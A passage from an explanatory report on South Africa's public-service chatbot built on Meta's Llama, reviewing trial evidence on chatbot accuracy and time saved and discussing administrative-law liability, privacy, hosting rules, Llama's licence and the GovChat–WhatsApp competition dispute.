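Beyond that range, a more accurate chatbot hardly helped. Even when every suggestion was right, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right, because they often rejected the chatbot's answer. If South African officials behaved the same way, raising the chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 98% would improve their work little unless they also had good reason to trust it.

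### When the suggestion was wrong

For 35 of the questions, most of them hard, Gosciak and colleagues could compare caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. Three-quarters of the unaided caseworkers answered these correctly, but fewer than a third did so after seeing a wrong suggestion. These figures also give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. If it is right on a share *p* of easy questions, the caseworkers' expected accuracy is:

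85.4*p* + 29.7(1 − *p*)

This equals the unaided 75% when *p* is about 0.81. For hard questions, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.17. A chatbot that was right 70% of the time would therefore make staff worse at easy questions and much better at hard ones. The threshold for easy questions is uncertain because it is based on only four questions, all of which language models had sometimes got wrong. Still, a personnel officer who already knows the annual leave rules probably has little to gain from asking the chatbot about them.

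The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically zero. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, whatever the quality, and more experienced caseworkers did little better. This counts against the idea that trained officials will notice when an answer about pay or leave looks odd. However, the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas a personnel officer could check the circular.

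About 37% of the caseworkers failed a question designed to check that they were reading carefully. The researchers kept these caseworkers in the results because staff in real offices are also distracted. They suggest quoting the policy word for word beside each answer, and are studying whether that improves accuracy.

### Longer documents at the Central Bank of Ireland

Personnel officers also have to find answers in long documents, a task the Los Angeles experiment did not test. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, ran a trial with 143 staff of Ireland's central bank. Participants chose either to answer questions about insurers' financial reports or to analyse a large set of insurance data. Some were then randomly given access to a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The graders did not know who had used it.

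| Task and measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: average quality score | 2.21 | 1.89 |
| Documents: average time | 33 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Data: average score out of 40 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Data: average time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The documents task is much closer to what the Batho Pele chatbot is for, and staff with AI did it faster and better. They did well when the answer was in one section of a report, and worse when they had to collect it from several. A question about an entry-level clerk can be answered from one place if the chatbot finds the right directive, but a question about an engineer's salary clearly requires collecting information from several, since it involves thirteen handbook items.

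Staff who had scored in the bottom half on a preliminary test seemed to gain the most from AI, with their average score rising from 1.38 to 2.12. Some of that rise may be chance, since people selected for low scores often do better the next time. The evidence for stronger staff is more convincing because it includes a comparison group. Scores in the top half fell to 2.28 with AI and 2.05 without it on the main task, which was longer and slightly harder.

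### Advisers and policy experts in Britain

At Citizens Advice, a British charity, supervisors check answers from an AI assistant called Caddy before advisers use them. *Caddy*, a summary from the British government's AI incubator and its partners, describes a randomised trial of the assistant. Supervisors passed on 80% of its answers without changes, usually within about four minutes of the question. The results came from more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Advisers with Caddy were about twice as likely as the comparison group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

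A later government page, *Building better frontline services*, states that Caddy halved response times, but no published comparison of how often the two groups gave correct advice has been found. Confidence is a poor substitute for such a comparison, since the Los Angeles caseworkers were bad at judging their chatbot. Supervisors also had to spend time changing or withholding the other 20% of answers. None of the launch reports mentions a similar check on the Batho Pele chatbot's answers, and such checks would be hard to provide for every department in the country.

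England's Department for Education tried an assistant in a setting very like the DPSA's. A central team of specialists writes policy guidance and spends much of its time answering questions from regional officers. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), by the contractor dxw, describes a three-month project in which officers first tried the assistant on old questions, then used it on new ones for two weeks and kept diaries. The account gives no figures and the project had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the trials, but it explains well where such a tool helps.

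The assistant helped officers find the relevant passage in long guidance. It could not answer questions that depended on local circumstances or judgement, and it saved no time on questions officers could already answer from memory. dxw also found that answers seemed less useful when the documents covered many parts of a complicated subject. That could be a problem for a chatbot covering leave, pay, recruitment and discipline, although the DPSA could reduce it by letting users choose a subject first. Specialists liked formal answers with exact references, but generalists found these harder to use, so the team used different styles for different parts of an answer.

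This suggests a narrower first group of users than the DPSA announced. Its own policy specialists could use the chatbot to find passages before replying to departments, and they would be the most likely to notice a repealed rule.

### Measured and reported time

The most widely quoted figures for time saved come from asking staff. Most concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in office programs such as Word and Outlook that does many jobs besides answering questions about rules. *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, a British government press release, reports a saving equivalent to nearly two working weeks a year for each of more than 20,000 officials. That trial relied on staff reports and had no formal comparison group.

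*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (DWP, 2026), by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 non-users. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, after allowing for differences in jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI. However, the users had volunteered or been nominated by managers or colleagues, and nobody had recorded how long their work took before the trial. The trial also left out frontline staff such as those in jobcentres.

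A smaller study shows how far reported and measured time can differ. For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 staff of another British department kept diaries for a week and estimated how long each task would have taken without Copilot. The average saving for searches was 1.1 hours, but it fell to 0.7 hours once the evaluators counted as lost the time spent on unused results and on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot.

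The evaluators then watched and timed six users and five non-users doing set tasks. Users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for non-users. But users took longer to analyse data in Excel, at 25 minutes compared with about 21, and made more mistakes, although the diaries had shown a time saving on data analysis. With so few people, one slow worker could explain much of either difference. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

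| Study | Comparison | Source of the times | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues | Random | Test software | 37 seconds a question, against 38 without |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues, documents task | Random | Staff noted their own times | 33 minutes, against 50 without |
| Department for Business and Trade, report summaries | Similar colleagues | Observer | About 13 minutes, against 42 without |
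| Department for Business and Trade, searches | None | Staff estimates | 0.7 hours saved per search |
| DWP | Non-users | Staff estimates | 19 minutes saved a day |

Chatbots could still save time despite the Los Angeles result. That trial did not test whether a chatbot shortens searches, because the unaided caseworkers answered from memory, and the caseworkers with the chatbot's help did not have to type a question. The Irish result is probably the best guide to the time AI saves in searching documents, because both groups did the same task and staff were randomly assigned to use AI or work without it, although they recorded their own times.

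### The net time saved

A saving on searching can disappear once checks and mistakes are included. Suppose the Batho Pele chatbot saves a personnel officer 10 minutes of searching per question, and the officer spends 4 minutes checking each answer. One answer in ten is still wrong, and putting it right takes 40 minutes. These numbers are invented. The average gain per question is:

10 − 4 − (0.1 × 40) = 2 minutes

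The officer would break even if 15% of answers were wrong, or if each mistake took an hour to correct. Other changes to the example have large effects.

| Change to the example | Average gain per question |
|---|---|
| None | 2 minutes |
| Checking takes 1 minute because the rule appears beside the answer | 5 minutes |
| One answer in 20 is wrong | 4 minutes |
| 27% of answers are wrong, as in the earlier translation example | −4.8 minutes |
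| A mistake takes four hours to correct | −18 minutes |

Checking an answer takes 4 minutes, which is worthwhile only if it prevents enough mistakes. If a mistake wastes 40 minutes, checking has to prevent at least one for every ten questions. If it wastes four hours, as a dispute about pay easily could, preventing one for every sixty questions is enough. Officials might therefore sensibly check every answer about pay, appointments or discipline, and be more relaxed about answers on where to find a form.

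The people who save time may not be those who lose it. An officer who gives an employee the wrong allowance saves 10 minutes, but the employee and whoever handles the complaint lose 40 minutes. A survey of officers would measure only the time saved.

The total time saved also depends on how often officials use the chatbot. If each question saves 2 minutes, asking ten questions a day would save an officer 20 minutes a day, but asking one a week would save less than two hours a year. The second rate may be closer to actual use. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, summarises a 14-week pilot of Nava's live chatbot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used it, entering an average of 14 questions each, and use declined over time. The pilot was too small to establish whether the chatbot made their work easier.

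The same summary gives the improvement in accuracy as 40%. This is apparently the relative increase in the randomised experiment, where the gain was 21 percentage points over caseworkers' unaided accuracy of 49%.

Nava Labs, the part of the company that ran the pilot, also explained why caseworkers stopped using the chatbot. Some forgot about it because they needed it only once or twice a month. Others already knew the answer or preferred official websites, and some feared passing on outdated rules and wanted to see when each answer was last updated. Caseworkers used the chatbot more at sites where staff took part in training and where colleagues and managers encouraged its use.

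### Technology skills in the South African public service

None of these trials included a South African office. The Irish participants worked for a central bank, and the British ones worked for government departments or local offices of a charity. The published results don't compare accuracy between languages. A Sepedi-speaking clerk who shares a computer might save much less time than an Irish central bank employee, or much more if the clerk would otherwise have to phone head office and wait for a reply.

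The main South African study of officials' skills gives some idea of the difference. Researchers from several universities did the study for the Public Service Sector Education and Training Authority, which plans training for the sector. According to Mzekandaba (2025), in *Tech, skills mismatch debilitates SA’s public service*, between 2023 and mid-2024 they interviewed officials in various institutions, held focus groups and reviewed earlier research. Neither Mzekandaba's report nor the researchers' own article gives the number of participants.

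Maserumule, Mlambo and colleagues report in *South Africa's civil servants are missing skills* that most officials had heard of technologies such as AI but did not know how to use them to improve public services. Some departments that deal directly with citizens, including home affairs and social development, lacked the necessary tools and devices. Awareness of AI has probably grown since mid-2024, but greater awareness does not fix a shortage of equipment. That shortage would affect Buthelezi's plan to extend the chatbot to frontline services more than its first use in personnel offices.

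The study also found weaknesses that a chatbot would not fix, including poor financial management skills. Training might not fix them either if departments treat it as a formality. The government started HR Connect, a personnel data system, in 2009, but departments use it mainly to account for their training budgets and seldom to identify missing skills. Some people told the researchers that it was inactive. If the DPSA measured chatbot training only by attendance, it could repeat this mistake. A short test in which officials had to spot a wrong answer would be more informative, given the results from Los Angeles.

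*Utilising an AI chatbot to support smart digital government for Society 5.0* (Shekgola and Modiba, 2025) examines chatbots in national departments, which fall within the DPSA's remit. Shekgola and Modiba analysed existing literature and drew on their own experience, but did not survey officials or test a chatbot. They conclude that chatbots could provide government information at any hour and spare citizens long queues. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is not evidence that any department has achieved these benefits.

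Their account of what departments would need is more useful. It includes training data in South African languages, links between systems that now work separately, and fast, reliable internet, especially in rural areas. They suggest that citizens could also reach chatbots through libraries and internet cafés, but having to travel to a library to ask about a government job is less convenient than "instant access" implies.

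### Taxpayers' opinions of Lwazi

For a master's thesis at the University of Johannesburg, *Exploring user experiences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots as virtual conversational agents*, Mongwe (2025) surveyed 233 taxpayers about Lwazi, the South African Revenue Service's chatbot. The taxpayers, who were visiting the service's branches in metropolitan and other areas, rated statements about privacy, risk, ease of use, efficiency and satisfaction on five-point scales.

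Taxpayers' satisfaction with Lwazi was neutral to slightly positive. Their ratings of its efficiency averaged 3.27, just above the midpoint of 3, and they were particularly concerned about how quickly it resolved queries. For ease of use, they rated the clarity of its language highest and its accessibility to people with different levels of digital skill lowest. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between metropolitan and other areas.

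Because of how the sample was drawn, these averages may not represent taxpayers in general. Mongwe used snowball sampling, in which participants help recruit others, so people with similar experiences may have been overrepresented. Surveying people at branches could also have lowered the ratings, since taxpayers whose problems Lwazi had solved had less reason to come in. On the other hand, people who found chatbots too difficult may never have tried Lwazi and so had little to report.

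Satisfaction rose strongly with ease of use and efficiency, and fell as concerns about risk grew. People who knew more about Lwazi's privacy measures also tended to be more satisfied. This does not prove that explaining privacy increases satisfaction, because satisfied users may pay more attention to such explanations or rate everything higher. Telling officials what happens to the questions they type would still be inexpensive for the DPSA.

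Mongwe did not check Lwazi's answers against tax law, so these ratings, like those from Namibia, do not measure how often the chatbot was right.

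## Legal responsibility, privacy and dependence on Meta

The minister plans to have the chatbot cover social grants. An official could then ask it for the child support grant's income limit, get last year's figure, and refuse a mother whose income lies between the old limit and the current one. That refusal would break the law even though the figure came from the chatbot.

### A wrong refusal

The *Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, 2000* (Parliament of the Republic of South Africa, 2000), or PAJA, allows people to ask a court to review administrative action. Broadly, this means a decision made under public power that harms someone's rights and has a direct legal effect on them. The refusal fits this definition, but the chatbot's answer does not because it is not a decision. The mother's case is therefore against the grants agency, and she can win it without suing the DPSA, Juicetel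 or Meta, or knowing that the official used a chatbot.

Her best ground is that an error of law materially influenced the decision. She does not have to prove that the official was careless or acted in bad faith. She could also argue that the official overlooked a relevant consideration, the current limit. Another ground covers decisions taken on the "unauthorised or unwarranted dictates of another person or body". A chatbot is neither a person nor a body, so if the official simply obeyed it, she would have to argue that the department behind it had dictated the result. If she had also failed another condition for the grant, the wrong limit might have made no difference and her challenge could fail.

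PAJA gives her 90 days to request written reasons and the agency another 90 days to provide them. If the agency gives no adequate reasons, the court presumes that it had none unless the agency proves otherwise. She must normally complete any internal appeal before going to court, and then has 180 days to start a case. If there is no internal appeal, she could start a case as late as 360 days after the refusal (90 + 90 + 180).

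The written reasons are her best chance of finding the mistake. If the letter states the limit the official applied, she or an advice office can compare it with the current one. They could not make that comparison from a letter that says only that she does not qualify.

If she wins, the court will usually set the refusal aside and send the application back for a new decision. It can grant the application itself or order compensation only in exceptional cases. A separate claim for damages would be difficult, because South African courts have been slow to make the state pay for honest mistakes in administrative decisions. Going to the High Court over a monthly grant makes little financial sense without free legal help, so the internal appeal matters more than judicial review to most applicants.

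The Promotion of Administrative Justice Act (PAJA) is less useful for the subjects the chatbot now covers. In the 2009 Gcaba case, which concerned a police officer passed over for a post, the Constitutional Court held that public service employment disputes are generally not administrative action. An employee who loses an allowance because the chatbot gave a wrong answer would normally use the grievance procedure and then the labour dispute system, as Mathibeli did over the upgrade of a legal post. The law is less clear for an outside applicant whom a department rejects for lacking experience that the rules do not require.

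### A wrong promise

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the mother that she qualifies. She turns down paid work to stay below the limit it gave her, and the agency then correctly refuses the grant. She might rely on estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably acted on it to their detriment.

South African courts limit its use against the state. In the Supreme Court of Appeal's *City of Tshwane Metropolitan Municipality v RPM Bricks (Pty) Ltd* (2007), a company had agreed to supply coal to two municipal power stations by rail. When no wagons were available, it delivered by road, and the municipality approved higher prices by letter. The municipality paid them for several months, then said it had attached the wrong price list to the letter. The company sued for R2.6 million and won in the High Court.

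The company lost on appeal because, under a provincial law, only the municipal council could change the contract, and it had not done so. The judges accepted that the company had been misled, but held that estoppel could not give employees a power that the law reserved for the council. They distinguished this from cases where a public body has the necessary power but neglects its own internal formalities. People who contract with such a body in good faith may assume that it has followed them. The company could have claimed for the benefit the municipality had received from the coal, but chose not to.

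By this reasoning, the legal income limit still applies even if a chatbot quotes a higher one. The mother might have a stronger case if the chatbot had sent her to the wrong counter and the agency had rejected her form only for that reason, although the cases on internal formalities mostly concern contracts. The Constitutional Court was just as strict in 2022, when it rejected a company's R52 million claim under an agreement that a municipality had made without meeting the legal requirements.

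Legitimate expectation, a more flexible doctrine, protects people who reasonably rely on a public body's promise or settled practice. The Supreme Court of Appeal's judgment in *Duncan v The Minister of Environmental Affairs and Tourism* (2009) lists four requirements, and a chatbot's answer could fail any of them.

| Requirement | Difficulty for someone relying on the chatbot |
|---|---|
| The statement was clear and unqualified | A warning to check answers could count as a qualification |
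| The decision-maker caused the expectation | The DPSA owns the chatbot, but another body usually makes the decision |
| The expectation was reasonable | The government's name on the tool helps, but known errors count against it |
| The decision-maker could lawfully make the statement | A promise of something the law forbids fails |

Glen Duncan, a commercial fisherman, had held a four-year licence for a 16.58-metre boat. He expected a long-term licence for the same boat, although the new policy favoured vessels of about 10 metres or less. The court found that the earlier licence contained no promise about the next one. The Supreme Court of Appeal had also required a representation and reasonable reliance in *South African Veterinary Council v Szymanski* (2003), a dispute over an examination pass mark.

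Even a legitimate expectation usually entitles a person only to a fair procedure, such as notice and a chance to respond before the decision. The judges in Duncan's case left open whether a court could order the expected outcome. In *A future for the doctrine of substantive legitimate expectation?*, Murcott (2015) describes a few cases in which lower courts had ordered the outcome, including one about a letter confirming terms of employment, but notes that the courts did not properly explain why.

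The most helpful precedent for a citizen is a dispute over school subsidies. In 2008 KwaZulu-Natal's education department published approximate subsidies for independent schools for the following financial year, then cut them by 30% from May 2009. As Murcott explains, the Constitutional Court found no contract and declined to decide the case on legitimate expectation, but still ordered the department to pay part of the money on grounds of reliance, accountability and rationality. That promise was public and came from the department responsible for paying. A chatbot's answer to one person is a much weaker basis for a claim, particularly if they did not save a copy.

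The law can therefore undo a wrongful refusal, but it will rarely make the state honour an unlawful promise. Someone planning to leave a job or spend money because of a favourable answer should first get a written decision from the body with the power to make it.

### The official's share of the burden

SAnews reported that Buthelezi told the launch audience the chatbot supports decisions with the "accountability that only a human can provide", and he made a similar point in his magazine article. For decisions, this matches PAJA. The official has the legal power, sees the application and can look up the rule. If officials could blame the chatbot, they would have less reason to check it, and applicants might have nobody to hold responsible for a refusal.

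The public seems to assign responsibility in the same way. In April 2026 Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft national AI policy because it cited research that did not exist. Business Day's editorial *AI policy needs human oversight* (2026) observes that hardly anyone cared which AI system had invented the references, and that the minister got the blame. It argues that people who use AI have an extra duty to check its work, particularly if they lead organisations.

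Leaders have good reason to share responsibility. A personnel officer can check a quoted circular but cannot know that the knowledge base lacks a later one. In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers were also poor at recognising bad suggestions. Because the Public Service Act requires heads of department to discipline staff who break a directive, a junior employee could face a hearing for following advice from the DPSA's own tool. Having relied on the tool should at least reduce the penalty.

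Blaming individuals would also do little to prevent the next mistake, because only whoever maintains the documents can correct an outdated income limit for every office. It would be fairer to hold officials responsible for checking answers that affect someone's rights, and the DPSA responsible for the documents, warnings and known faults. This would require records of the chatbot's answers and the version of each rule it used. SAnews' *Morolong maps out a digital-first public service* (2026) reports a speech in which deputy minister Kenny Morolong similarly called for the government to keep the records needed to explain decisions made with AI. He cited section 195 of the Constitution, which requires public administration to give people timely, accessible and accurate information.

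### Personal details in questions

Keeping records creates a privacy problem. An official might ask, "Can Ms Nkosi take more sick leave for depression?" The question links a named person to health information, which the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA) protects more strictly than ordinary personal details.

POPIA places most duties on the "responsible party", the organisation that decides why and how to use the information. This is probably the DPSA for the chatbot's records, and perhaps also the department whose official typed the question. The responsible party needs a lawful reason to use the information, and may collect only what is relevant and not excessive for a specific purpose. It must tell people how it uses their information, keep the information secure and delete it once it has no reason to hold it. People can ask what it holds about them and have mistakes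 corrected. After a breach, it must notify the Information Regulator, which enforces the Act, and normally the people affected.

A company that handles the information on the department's behalf, as Juicetel or a hosting firm might, is an "operator". The responsible party needs a written contract that requires the operator to maintain security measures. The partners have not published their contract, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes this requirement.

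POPIA also restricts decisions with serious consequences that are based solely on automated profiling of a person. This restriction probably doesn't cover a chatbot that only quotes leave rules. It would be more likely to cover one that assessed Ms Nkosi's record and recommended refusing her leave, especially if officials approved its recommendations without reading them.

The simplest way to protect employees is to keep their names out of questions. The leave rules are the same for everyone in Ms Nkosi's position, so the official could ask about "an employee" and get the same answer. The chatbot could display a reminder and remove identity numbers before storing a question. The DPSA could then keep the question, the answer and the version of the rule for later disputes, with much less risk to the employee. Software would miss some personal details, especially in small offices where a job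 title is enough to identify someone.

#### Hosting in South Africa or abroad

If the chatbot sends questions to a computer abroad, section 72 of POPIA applies. It allows the transfer if the recipient is subject to a law, binding company rules or an agreement that gives adequate protection. It also allows transfers made with the person's consent, for certain contracts or for the person's benefit. Consent would be hard to rely on when an official types in a citizen's name, because the official probably has not asked the citizen.

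The DPSA's own rules are stricter. Michalsons, a South African law firm, explains that a DPSA directive on cloud computing, in force since 14 January 2022, requires government data to stay in South Africa. Departments may rely on section 72 only if keeping the data in the country is not practically possible. That exception would be hard to justify for Llama, since anyone with suitable computers can run it in South Africa.

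The directive also requires a risk assessment and a business case, which the DPSA must approve before a department uses a cloud service. For this chatbot, the DPSA would have to approve its own. The contract must specify where the provider stores and processes data, that the department owns the data, and what happens to the data when the contract ends. If the chatbot runs in a cloud, these documents should already exist, and publishing them would answer several open questions about the chatbot.

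American law can require companies under its jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it in South Africa. A state data centre or a purely South African host would reduce this risk, but would not necessarily be more secure against hackers.

### The draft directive on digital services

The government gazette of 20 September 2024 contains the notice for the Department of Public Service and Administration's *Draft Determination and Directive on Digital Services* (2024). The draft was to set norms and standards for digital services in the public service and direct departments on how to implement them. The public had 30 working days to comment, until early November.

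No version adopted by the minister has been found, so the draft probably places no binding duties on the chatbot or its owner. The notice describes only the draft's purpose and refers readers to the DPSA's website for the text, so it doesn't show what a final version would require of a chatbot. The department could use the final version to require test results, update dates and a human contact for every automated service, including its own. The national AI policy is also being redrafted, and iAfrica reports that the communications department aims to take it to Cabinet by March 2027.

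### Llama's licence and Meta's newer models

Meta's licence for Llama 4, which is much like the one for Llama 3.1, lets organisations use, copy and modify the model free of charge. Only those that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission. An organisation that offers others a service built on Llama must display the words "Built with Llama". Meta can end the licence if an organisation breaks its terms, and the organisation must then delete the model.

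The licence also affects who pays for mistakes. Meta provides Llama without a warranty, and the licensee agrees to indemnify Meta against other people's claims arising from its use. If a citizen sued Meta over a wrong answer, the cost could fall on the DPSA or Juicetel, unless their partnership contract provides otherwise. Meta's usage policy also forbids licensees to hide their systems' known dangers from the people who use them. If the DPSA found that the chatbot often gave wrong answers in siSwati and did not tell users, it could arguably be in breach.

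Meta's commitment to Llama had weakened before the DPSA launched its chatbot. In April 2026 the company released a new model, Muse Spark, but did not publish its weights. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, gave Muse Spark 52 points on its index, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. When asked whether the Llama line would continue, a Meta spokesperson said only that the current models would remain available as open source.

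Meta later returned to releasing open weights. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. This helps anyone who wants to keep using Meta's open models, but it does not bring back Llama. Meta also changed direction twice within four months, which makes its plans a poor basis for a government's long-term planning.

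If Meta stops releasing Llama models, a department that holds a copy of the weights can keep running it under the existing licence. It can move the model to another host, train it further or pay a different company to maintain it. The chatbot's facts should come mainly from the knowledge base, so an old model could still use a new circular to answer questions.

The department cannot make Meta fix faults, improve the model's Sepedi or release a successor. Its staff would also need to keep the surrounding software secure. If Juicetel or Meta runs the model and the department has no copy, that company could withdraw the version the department uses. The right to download it again would be little help if the department lacked the computers or staff to run it.

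The department should be able to move to another open model, because the circulars and their dates don't depend on any particular one. If it also changed the embedding model used for searching, it would have to recalculate the vectors for every passage, but this is routine work. Testing would take more effort, because a new model might be better in English but worse in Xitsonga, so the department would need to repeat its checks in all nine languages. The move would be much easier if the contract gave the department the prompts, test questions, logs and software as well as the documents.

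### GovChat's fight over WhatsApp

If the department uses WhatsApp to reach people, it may find WhatsApp harder to replace than Llama. GovChat, an earlier South African service, let citizens use WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger to apply for grants, report municipal problems and rate public services. Its founder, Eldrid Jordaan, said in Liew's *How a chatbot is improving citizen services and promoting active citizenry* that it handled about 12,000 messages a minute at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to GovChat's website, 8 million citizens were able to apply for a grant without queuing. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a messaging service can reach far more people than a new government app.

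In *GovChat heads to tribunal over WhatsApp de-platforming threat*, McLeod (2021) reported that Jordaan had asked the Competition Tribunal for urgent protection because Facebook, as Meta was then called, had allegedly threatened to remove GovChat from WhatsApp. The Tribunal granted temporary relief that kept the service connected. According to TechCentral, it found, on the evidence so far, that WhatsApp was dominant among smartphone messaging apps in South Africa. It did not find that Facebook had broken the law.

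The Competition Commission, which investigates such complaints, then referred the case to the Tribunal for prosecution. Access Partnership's *South Africa's Competition Commission intends to prosecute WhatsApp for abuse of dominance* explains that, in the Commission's view, Meta's terms for businesses using WhatsApp protected Meta from potential competition by GovChat and from the services GovChat could develop with its data. The Commission asked for a fine of 10% of turnover. According to the Cape Argus (2023), it also asked for orders to stop Meta from removing GovChat and from enforcing the disputed terms.

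Meta argues in its defence that GovChat broke the contract for using WhatsApp, according to Legalbrief's *Commission targets Facebook and subsidiaries*. The law firm Werksmans explains that if the dispute is only about a contract, WhatsApp may remove a customer that breaks the terms, but if removal would shut GovChat out of the market, it may be an abuse of dominance even though the contract allows it. Mthembu (2022), in *Competition Commission gets competition wrong*, sided with Meta, arguing that GovChat had built its business on another company's infrastructure. That was a commercial risk, but millions of grant applicants who had no part in the contract also stood to lose the service.

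The case had not reached trial by December 2025, when the Tribunal held three days of hearings on evidence and on who could take part (Daily Maverick, *Competition Tribunal tests limits of GovChat evidence in Meta dominance case*). The Tribunal has also ordered Meta to explain more fully how it searches its records for evidence (Daily Maverick, *Competition Tribunal ruling in GovChat case could be a game-changer*). By then GovChat was describing itself as a dormant shell (Daily Maverick, *Meta pushes for clarity as GovChat claims dormant shell status*). No final ruling has been found.

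The DPSA is in a stronger position than GovChat was, because Meta is its partner and has publicly promoted the project. But the partnership could end, and even a successful complaint could come too late to save the chatbot. If the chatbot uses WhatsApp, the department could protect users from losing access by offering the same answers on its own website and through a text-menu service that works on basic phones.
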